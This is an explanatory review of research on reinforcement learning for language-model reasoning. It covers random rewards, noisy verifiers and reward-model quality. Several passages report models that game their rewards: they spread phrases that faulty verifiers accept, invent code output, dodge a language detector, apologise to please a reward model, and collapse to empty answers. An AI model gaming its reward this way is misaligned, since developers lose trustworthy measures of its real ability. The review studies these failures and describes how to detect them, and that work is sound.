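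The starting score was also easy to raise. Putting a paragraph of meaningless Latin filler before each question lifted the untrained model from 49.4% to 68.8%, only two points below its score after training on random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the untrained model did much better without the chat template, the standard markers that developers put around a conversation. Much of the apparent gain from RL only raised the score with the template to what the untrained model already scored without it. Chandak and colleagues criticize *Spurious Rewards*, among other papers, for understating how well the untrained model can do.

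This makes the 21.4 points less impressive, but it doesn't explain why random rewards moved the model in a useful direction.

### Clipping in the update rule

Shao and colleagues explain the gains as a side effect of clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. GRPO makes several updates on each batch of answers, and clipping discourages updates that move a token's probability too far from its value when the model wrote the answer. In these runs, the limit was 20% in either direction.

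Once a token's probability has risen more than 20%, clipping blocks updates that would raise it further but not updates that would lower it. The average push on that token is then downward, even if the rewards are random. Once its probability has fallen more than 20%, clipping blocks further decreases instead, and the average push is upward.

Clipping treats common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach its upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, because a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping can only push it up. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Over many updates, the model should therefore do more of what it already tended to do, which for this Qwen model included writing code.

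To test this, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off. The runs no longer improved on average, and code use did not rise in the same way. However, deleting the clipping limit made training very unstable, and some of those runs still reached high scores. Shao and colleagues also avoided clipping by changing the batch sizes. This gave steadier results but meant only an eighth as many updates, which may partly explain why those runs did not improve.

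In June 2025, Shao and colleagues offered clipping as a hypothesis for the score gains. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, they present it as the explanation and add that such gains need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained the same model on the same problems with nearly the same settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs often improved without clipping, and some runs with it got worse. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

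That calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs because it compares only the sizes of the two effects. Under random rewards, the ordinary effect averages out to zero, so a much smaller effect from clipping could still matter if it were consistently in the same direction. The training runs without clipping still improved, which shows that clipping is not necessary for a gain.

Differences in method make the dispute hard to settle. In another challenge, described by Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm. But they used different training problems, a learning rate one fifth as large, half the batch size and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer.

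### Test questions seen in pretraining

Another possibility is that the vast amount of web text used to pretrain Qwen included published test problems and their solutions. Random rewards might then have made the model more likely to reproduce those answers.

Wu and colleagues checked this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue:

| Model and test | Completed the problem word for word | Gave the right final answer |
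|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The version of LiveMathBench tested came out in May 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5. Qwen's results also differed between older and newer problems from the AIME competition. Given the same share of the text, it completed 20% of the 2024 problems but none of the 2025 problems.

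Shao and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, rewards for anything other than correct answers changed scores by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 questions, so small differences are weak evidence. Rewarding correct answers still had a clear advantage on the 2025 exam.

Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of its 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains at most, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

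This shows that accurate rewards matter on that task, but not that memory explains the gains on MATH500. Long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in many ways, and the model may not have had a helpful habit that it rarely used. Also, exact answers were so rare that Wu and colleagues had the accurate reward give partial credit for close answers, so the experiment does not compare random rewards with ordinary pass/fail rewards.

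### Looking for the memorised answers inside the model

Memorisation alone doesn't explain why the model didn't give the answers before training. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for what changed inside the network. They first measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. As Qwen trained on wrong-answer rewards, the MATH500 answers became more predictable to it, while the full text of problem and answer became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. The researchers interpret Qwen's pattern as a sign that it formed a shortcut from the problem to a stored answer, which made it worse at ordinary language modelling.

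To locate the shortcut, they copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and counted how many correct answers returned. Many returned with layers up to 20, but far fewer did at layer 21. The researchers conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and later layers adapt to it. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons there raised or lowered performance on the contaminated tests, which is better evidence of a causal role than perplexity alone.

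However, Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model could have got some of those questions right because it wrote more code or presented its answers better, so the neurons may control several changes caused by training, not only memory. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, where leakage was not a concern, and the model improved on the same questions under correct, wrong and random rewards. Yan and colleagues attribute that to better formatting or latent abilities.

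### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more likely to benefit from random rewards. They calculate how much useful signal random rewards remove. A perfect verifier gives each correct answer more than the group's average reward. If c of G answers are correct, this extra reward adds up to c(1 − c/G). Random rewards give correct answers no extra reward on average, so the expected loss is the whole amount:

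expected loss = c(G − c) / G

The loss is 4 when 8 of 16 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The random variation also shrinks, which helps explain why stronger models have smoother training curves. But a smaller loss doesn't explain why scores rise, and the formula also gives 1.75 when only 2 answers are correct. Chen and colleagues add that a strong model's losses come more from unrewarded correct answers than from rewarded wrong ones, though this doesn't explain the improvement either.

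Their experiments are more persuasive. A Llama model trained to reason on a stronger model's outputs improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. On harder training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved reliably, but the Llama model and the much larger QwQ-32B still made early gains. The effect is therefore not unique to Qwen's mathematics models. This doesn't rule out memorisation, though, because Chen and colleagues say the Llama model's base model and teacher both show signs of having seen MATH500.

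Mao and colleagues separated the model from the quality of its answers. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later, after the developers had switched to more carefully selected text. Each checkpoint wrote answers to newly generated arithmetic word problems. Both checkpoints then trained on both sets of answers, with identical random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination:

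| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the difference cannot be explained by how many correct answers happened to earn a reward. Leaked test answers cannot explain it either, because the problems were new. The average gains are a fairer measure than the best run's gains, since picking the best run requires an answer key.

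The gains also depended on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. A later OLMo-2 checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems in its best run. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The instruction apparently brought out relevant behaviour that training could strengthen, even though it supplied no answers.

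### Random rewards as a probe

Random rewards cannot teach a model which answers are correct, so Mao and colleagues propose using them to find abilities that ordinary tests miss. They trained OLMo-2 checkpoints with correct and with random rewards and found three stages on arithmetic. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither kind of reward added more than about half a point on average. After 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. After the first 5 billion tokens of selected text, random rewards added 26.8 points.

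A low score before training can hide such differences. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

However, the probe is unreliable. The 26.8-point average gain came from eight runs, four of which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage of training, the average change ranged from an 11.8-point loss to that 26.8-point gain, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. A failed run is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, although a large gain is evidence that it had one it was not using. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that training may only teach the model to produce answers more reliably, without improving its understanding of the task.

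### What the reward itself adds

A gain from random rewards is evidence about the model, which may have a useful habit, a memorised answer or a starting score that understates its ability. Reward quality can still matter. At the OLMo checkpoint where correct rewards added 79.5 points, random ones added 4.3, so almost all of the gain depended on the rewards being correct.

With correct rewards, Qwen's use of code rose at first, as it did with random rewards, but then declined as the model became more accurate without code. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something beyond its old habit of using code.

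Random rewards are a useful control for other experiments. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Wang and colleagues' single labelled problem, its MATH500 score rose by 26.0 points, only 4.6 more than with random rewards. The 4.6 points are a rough estimate of what the labelled problem contributed, because random-reward runs vary and the two effects may overlap, but they are a better estimate than the full 26.0. Repeating the comparison on new test questions and in another model family would help to rule out memorised answers and behaviour peculiar to Qwen.

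## How much checking error reinforcement learning tolerates

Real verifiers are more accurate than a coin toss, but they still accept some wrong answers (false positives) and reject some correct ones (false negatives). If these errors are random, a simple formula gives how much error training can tolerate. The formula stops working when the model can learn to cause the errors.

### The gap between correct and wrong answers

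Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and that 40% of the model's answers are correct. The average reward is then

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38

GRPO makes an answer more likely if its reward beats the group's average. Here a correct answer earns 0.80 on average, which is 0.42 above the mean, and a wrong answer earns 0.10, which is 0.28 below it. With a perfect verifier, the mean would be 0.40 and the two distances would be 0.60 and 0.40. The errors shrink both distances to 70% of their proper size. That 0.7 is the difference between the two acceptance rates, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J:

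J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, so that J is −0.1. The average reward is 0.56. Correct answers average 0.06 less than that and wrong answers 0.04 more, so training makes wrong answers more common. A verifier's overall accuracy can be misleading. With the same model, a verifier that rejected every answer would be right 60% of the time, but its J would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from its rewards.

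Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, p is the probability of a wrong answer, η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards:

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Everything after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers gradually disappear (J above zero) or replace the correct ones (J below zero). The size of J affects only the speed, which Rad and colleagues sum up as "rate, not fate". With a J of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier but reaches the same result.

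### What the formula assumes

The main assumption is that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, so all wrong answers have the same chance of passing, whatever their wording, length or format. The model can then earn more reward only by being right more often.

J can also vary between questions. If the answer key for a question is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts a wrong one, so J is negative for that question even if it is 0.7 overall. This is why the wrong labels in Zhu and Kang's experiments did more than slow training down.

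The formula also leaves out the penalty that many RL systems apply when a model drifts too far from its starting point. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with such a penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy however long training lasts. The errors weaken the effect of the rewards but not that of the penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy. When Rad and colleagues include the penalty in their own equations, accuracy also settles at an intermediate level.

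A developer who knows both error rates can correct for them on average. Subtracting the false-positive rate from each reward and dividing by J gives correct answers an average reward of 1 and wrong answers an average reward of 0. For the first verifier above, a pass becomes (1 − 0.1) / 0.7, or about 1.29, and a fail becomes about −0.14. When J is close to zero, the corrected rewards become very large and vary widely from one answer to the next. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected for them, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding. Their method assumes that the model being trained cannot influence the errors.

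### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly changing the unit tests' verdicts. They ran each setting five times and measured what share of 594 other problems the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
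|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. The collapse at J = −0.1 was surprisingly severe for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer answers, which would lower J further because answers over the length limit earn nothing. The experiment provides less evidence about "rate, not fate", because training stopped after 1,410 steps, before the noisy runs had caught up. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that a gap persisted even with many more answers per problem.

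Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report smaller losses. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection and rewarded each program for the share of its three unit tests that it passed. To add noise, they reversed all the test results for a problem's whole group of 16 answers with a set probability. Late in training, the average score on 90 other problems was 0.890 without noise. It was less than 1 point lower at noise rates up to 20%, and 2 points lower at 30%. At 40%, the highest score reached during training was 8 points lower than without noise.

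These averages come from three to six runs per setting, so the real loss at 20% noise could be nearly 3 points. At 40% noise, the model became less reliable, but the range of problems it could solve did not shrink. Its best success rate with one attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 89.4%.

Even when errors are random, J does not fully determine how well training works. Reversing 10% of verdicts gives a J of 0.8 whether the reversals affect whole groups or single answers. But Qwen3-8B's best score was 0.900 without noise, 0.891 with group reversals and 0.864 with single-answer reversals. Group reversals leave nine groups in ten intact, while single-answer reversals introduce errors into most groups. With single-answer reversals, if only one answer in a group of 16 is correct, the verifier also passes an average of 1.5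 wrong ones, which share the credit with the correct answer. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite and reversed whole questions because they thought single-answer errors would do little harm. The comparison is not conclusive, since Plesner and colleagues ran the single-answer setting only twice.

When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still levelled off within 150 steps at about 72% on MATH500, close to its score without noise. That much noise reduces J to 0.2, which should have made learning five times slower. Training failed when they reversed the rewards for 50% of questions, which reduces J to zero.

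Much of this tolerance probably came from the model. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded common reasoning phrases without checking any answers, and the score still peaked at 70.2%. It later fell because the model kept re-examining its work until it ran out of space. The noisy verifier's best score was less than 2 points higher, so most of the improvement did not require checking which answers were correct.

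Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less error than Qwen. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, even though J was still 0.4, a value at which the formula predicts only slower learning. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar difference between Llama and Qwen with wrong labels. But the wider evidence relies heavily on Qwen, which was used in 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model.

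### Whether false positives cost more

In Rad and colleagues' experiment, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. With J at 0.3, the model solved 14.6% of problems when all the errors were false positives and 16.0% when they were all false negatives. Other results are mixed, although Gupta and Joshi treat the finding as general.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared false positives with false negatives on arithmetic problems in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. With J at 0.5, Qwen3-1.7B reached 82.2% with false positives and 84.1% with false negatives, which fits the pattern of false positives doing more harm. OLMo3-7B showed the opposite, reaching 87.4% with false positives and 80.0% with false negatives.

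Rad and colleagues' formula suggests a reason. The average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is J / σ, and σ is small when nearly all answers get the same reward. These are the values for the two verifiers with a J of 0.3:

| Share of the model's answers that are correct | J / σ with only false negatives | J / σ with only false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 1.56 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 1.76 |

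False positives should therefore do more harm while a model mostly fails, and false negatives should do more harm once it mostly succeeds. This fits Rad and colleagues' model, which never solved more than about a fifth of its problems, and OLMo, which solved close to 90%. It doesn't fit Qwen3-1.7B, which also became accurate but did slightly better with false negatives than with false positives. The calculation also assumes very large groups. With only four or eight answers per group, many groups have no effect because all their answers get the same reward, and this weakens the contrast between the two kinds of error.

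### Errors that a model can trigger

The first verifier in this section gave an average reward of 0.38 to an ordinary attempt and 0.80 to a correct answer. Suppose it also passes any output that contains a certain phrase. An output with the phrase then earns 1.0, so RL will make the phrase more common, whether or not it helps the model solve the problem.

Checking the verifier before training might not reveal this, because the measured error rates are correct only for the outputs the model writes at that time, and training changes those outputs. If one output in a thousand contains the phrase, the false-positive rate is barely above 10% and J is still about 0.7. Once every output contains it, the verifier accepts everything and J is zero.

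Egashira and colleagues used a deliberately faulty verifier to train models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. They could compute every correct answer, so they could track true accuracy during training. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with four answers per question.

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
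| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing the name of a programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The last two faults are almost the same rule but had very different effects. With the polite word, the models still worked through the arithmetic and improved until nearly every output contained the word. Almost every output then passed, which left little to learn from. With the programming language, the models began writing code they could not run and inventing its output. The resulting wrong answers earned full reward, so the models lost the ability they had started with. OLMo3-32B, a larger model, showed the same pattern.

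To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage:

conditional advantage = average advantage, under a correct verifier, of the outputs that contain the trigger

The conditional advantage is positive if outputs with the trigger are usually better than average and negative if they are worse. The researchers trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread and leave the model at a plateau. Phrases with a negative one caused collapse if they were common at the start, but tended to disappear if they were rare. One phrase with a conditional advantage of −0.13 appeared in 12.8% of outputs before training, and the model ended with a true average reward of 0.02. Another, with −0.14, appeared in only 5.9%, and the model reached 0.89, about as high as with a faultless verifier.

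The conditional advantage helps predict the effect of a known fault but not find an unknown one, because computing it requires knowing the trigger and having a correct verifier. A developer who had a correct verifier could train with it instead.

The harm also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the programming-language trigger worked 80% of the time, it greatly slowed learning but no longer caused complete collapse. When it worked half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as fast as with a correct verifier. Correct arithmetic then earned a reward of 1, more than the average of 0.5 for a wrong answer with the trigger. But on problems that a model almost never solves, such a trigger could still earn much more than an ordinary attempt.

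Lowering a verifier's error rate can even make the trained model less accurate. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted approximate answers to accept them only on one side of the correct value. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. A likely reason is that the original verifier rewarded being close, while the new one rewarded consistently guessing too high or too low.

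False negatives were usually less damaging because the models could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. But if a verifier rejects every answer on some topic, the model cannot avoid the error and learns nothing about that topic.

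Occasional access to a correct verifier helped, but how much the models needed depended on the fault. When the correct verifier was used for one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued improved later instead. Preventing the programming-language collapse required using it for one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

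### The errors of real verifiers

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for the verifiers that developers actually use. Three of their examples show how different the errors can be:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker on MATH500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge on MATH500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on correct and deliberately corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

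The last two have a similar J but mostly opposite errors. The judge's false positives are the greater worry if the model can learn to trigger them.

Answer checkers err mainly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected way. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science, where there are more ways to phrase an answer. Settings also make a large difference. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the reference.

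Test suites have the opposite weakness, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested case. The original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a more extensive suite rejected, although only about half of those were wrong on inspection. An automated attacker found incorrect fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks. Tests written by a language model can instead reject correct programs. In one study, 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to repair weak suites were defective in this way.

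Language-model judges tend to accept answers they should reject, and some accept answers with no content. Short, meaningless responses passed 80.6% of the time on average when Llama-3-70B was the judge and 14.6% when GPT-4o was. Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they often make the same mistakes. Nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

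Models do learn to exploit some of these faults during training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs became the same stock opening, which the judge accepted. In another, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers, and the pattern was established within about 170 steps.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced their unit tests with language-model judges. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.704 early on and then declined, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. This looks like reward hacking, but Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once and did not identify what the model was exploiting.

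But natural false positives do not always spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) found that gaps in MBPP's own tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20, and the false positives did not grow over 800 steps. A likely reason is that each gap was specific to one problem, so no single trick worked everywhere. Checking 16 of the model's programs per problem before training was enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives.

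For other verifiers, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also recommend tracking a more trustworthy score alongside the training reward. If the reward rises while that score stalls or falls, this suggests the model has found a fault in the verifier.

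## Whether a more accurate reward model is a better teacher

A reward model scores outputs in place of people. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks in the right order. But accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which affects how quickly a model learns from them.

### Accuracy and reward variance

Reward variance measures how far apart a reward model scores the outputs that the model in training, the student, is likely to produce for a prompt:

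reward variance = average of (score − mean score)²

Suppose a student writes outputs A, B and C equally often, where A is the best and C the worst. Two reward models score them:

| | Fine scores | Coarse scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for A, B and C | 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 (B and C tie) |
| Reward variance | 0.000067 | 0.22 |
| Score minus mean | +0.01, 0, −0.01 | +0.67, −0.33, −0.33 |
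| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | +1.41, −0.71, −0.71 |

The coarse reward model is less accurate, but it pushes the student towards A 67 times as hard as the more accurate one does if training subtracts the mean score from each score.

### Why low variance slows learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a lower limit on how long a student needs to improve by a given amount:

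time ≥ constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, and the constant depends on the student and the size of the improvement. In the example, the variance of the fine scores is about 3,300 times smaller, so the minimum time is about 15 times longer. The limit applies to improvement in both true quality and the reward model's score. When the student's likely outputs score almost the same, no small change to the student raises its average score much, so each update is small. Razin and colleagues also show that the updates cannot grow quickly later.

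*MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, proves a complementary result. For a basic RL algorithm, it derives a lower bound on expected improvement that is proportional to a prompt's reward variance.

Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can teach much more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. The accurate one gives nearly the same score to every output the student is likely to write. The inaccurate one scores a single good output far above the rest and ranks the others wrongly. With 1,000 possible outputs, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, but the student can still learn quickly to write the good output if it already does so occasionally.

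This proof uses a simplified student in which learning about one output has no direct effect on the others. It also shows only that, at almost any level of accuracy, there exist some reward models that teach well and others that teach badly.

The best reward model also depends on the student, the model being trained. Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally good, but one reward model gives a high score only to A and another only to B. A student that sometimes writes A but almost never B will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a student that sometimes writes B but almost never A. A ranking of reward models that ignores the student can therefore be misleading.

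### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes most of the difference between the two reward models in the example. A's advantage is +1.22 with the fine scores and +1.41 with the coarse ones. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two outputs per group, only the order of the scores matters. Scores of 0.52 and 0.50 then have the same effect as 1 and 0.

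However, the division also enlarges small errors. Suppose both reward models add 0.03 to any output with a bulleted list, and only C has one. The fine scores become 0.52, 0.51 and 0.53, so C, the worst output, gets an advantage of +1.22 and A gets 0. The coarse scores become 1, 0 and 0.03, and A still gets +1.41. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that the minimum noise in GRPO's updates is proportional to 1 / reward variance.

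Whether the division helps overall is less clear. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge and Liang (2026) prove that the division speeds up learning under certain conditions, but their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models found no statistically significant difference between ways of scaling rewards. Razin and colleagues saw the same pattern of results when they multiplied all the rewards by a constant.

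### Testing accuracy against variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a measure of true quality that was easy to compute, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. The student was Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow instructions.

They trained five reward models on pairs of outputs that ArmoRM had ranked. The student itself produced the pairs for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, depending on the reward model, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of outputs. They made a sixth reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They then put all the scores on a common scale.

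| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the student's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the student | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the student | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the student | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the student with RLOO, an RL method that compares outputs to the same prompt but does not divide by the standard deviation. After one pass through the prompts, they compared each reward model's properties with the improvement in true reward, meaning ArmoRM's score:

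| Property of the reward model | Correlation with true improvement |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the student's outputs | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy averaged | 0.94 |

The squeezed reward model ranked every pair correctly, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

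The correlations come from only six reward models. The negative correlations are partly a result of the design, because one of the six, the squeezed model, was built to be perfectly accurate but a slow teacher. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the student's own outputs rose together, so the experiment does not fully separate their effects. The squeezed model is better evidence that variance matters, because the student learned slowly from it even though it was perfectly accurate.

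In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama students with four public reward models. The best teacher varied from student to student, including in additional runs with GRPO. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every student. Training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true reward. High variance therefore speeds up training without ensuring that true reward improves.

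### When more training makes the model worse

The main argument for accuracy is that it helps prevent over-optimization, in which training keeps raising a reward model's score while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality and trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of outputs. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models.

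They tried both RL and best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far each method had moved the model's output probabilities from their starting values, using the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence. If this distance is d, true reward follows these curves:

best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

RL: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

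α represents the initial benefit of optimization, and β represents the growing harm from the reward model's errors. True reward rises at first and later falls. With best-of-n, it peaks at d = α / 2β, and the entire gain is gone at d = α / β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more labelled pairs generally gave higher true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models were barely better than chance. Weak evidence also suggested that reward models with the same error on unseen pairs were equally resistant to over-optimization, whatever their size. A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping training early, and did not improve the true reward at any given distance from that model.

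Over-optimization is still a problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less. The reward model's errors can be simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. The student kept apologising because this earned more reward, and training collapsed.

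More recent work has clarified how far it is worth optimizing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit that depends on the number of labelled pairs, M, and the KL divergence allowed, K:

largest true gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K exceeds log M, further optimization cannot raise the limit and may do harm. More labeled pairs allow more optimization, but the benefit grows very slowly. By this formula, going from 600 to 300,000 pairs raises the limit by only about 40%.

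Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M using a 70-billion-parameter judge and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula fitted well, though slightly less closely when random noise had changed 33.6% of the labels. But the researchers only selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model, so the result still needs testing in RL.

### Whether benchmarks predict the result of training

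A reward model's benchmark accuracy may not predict how good a student it trains. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better students than the most accurate ones did. They trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions and scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness.

However, they judged the students with three other reward models, whose accuracies were between 70% and 78%. These were only about a point more accurate than the most accurate teachers, so the judges' errors could have affected which teacher appeared best. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark, correlated with worse results after RL.

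In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that whether a more accurate reward model is a better teacher depends on how developers use it. For most prompts, their benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick the one good output out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. This makes sense because best-of-n sampling uses only the order of a reward model's scores, so both reward models in the earlier example would choose A.

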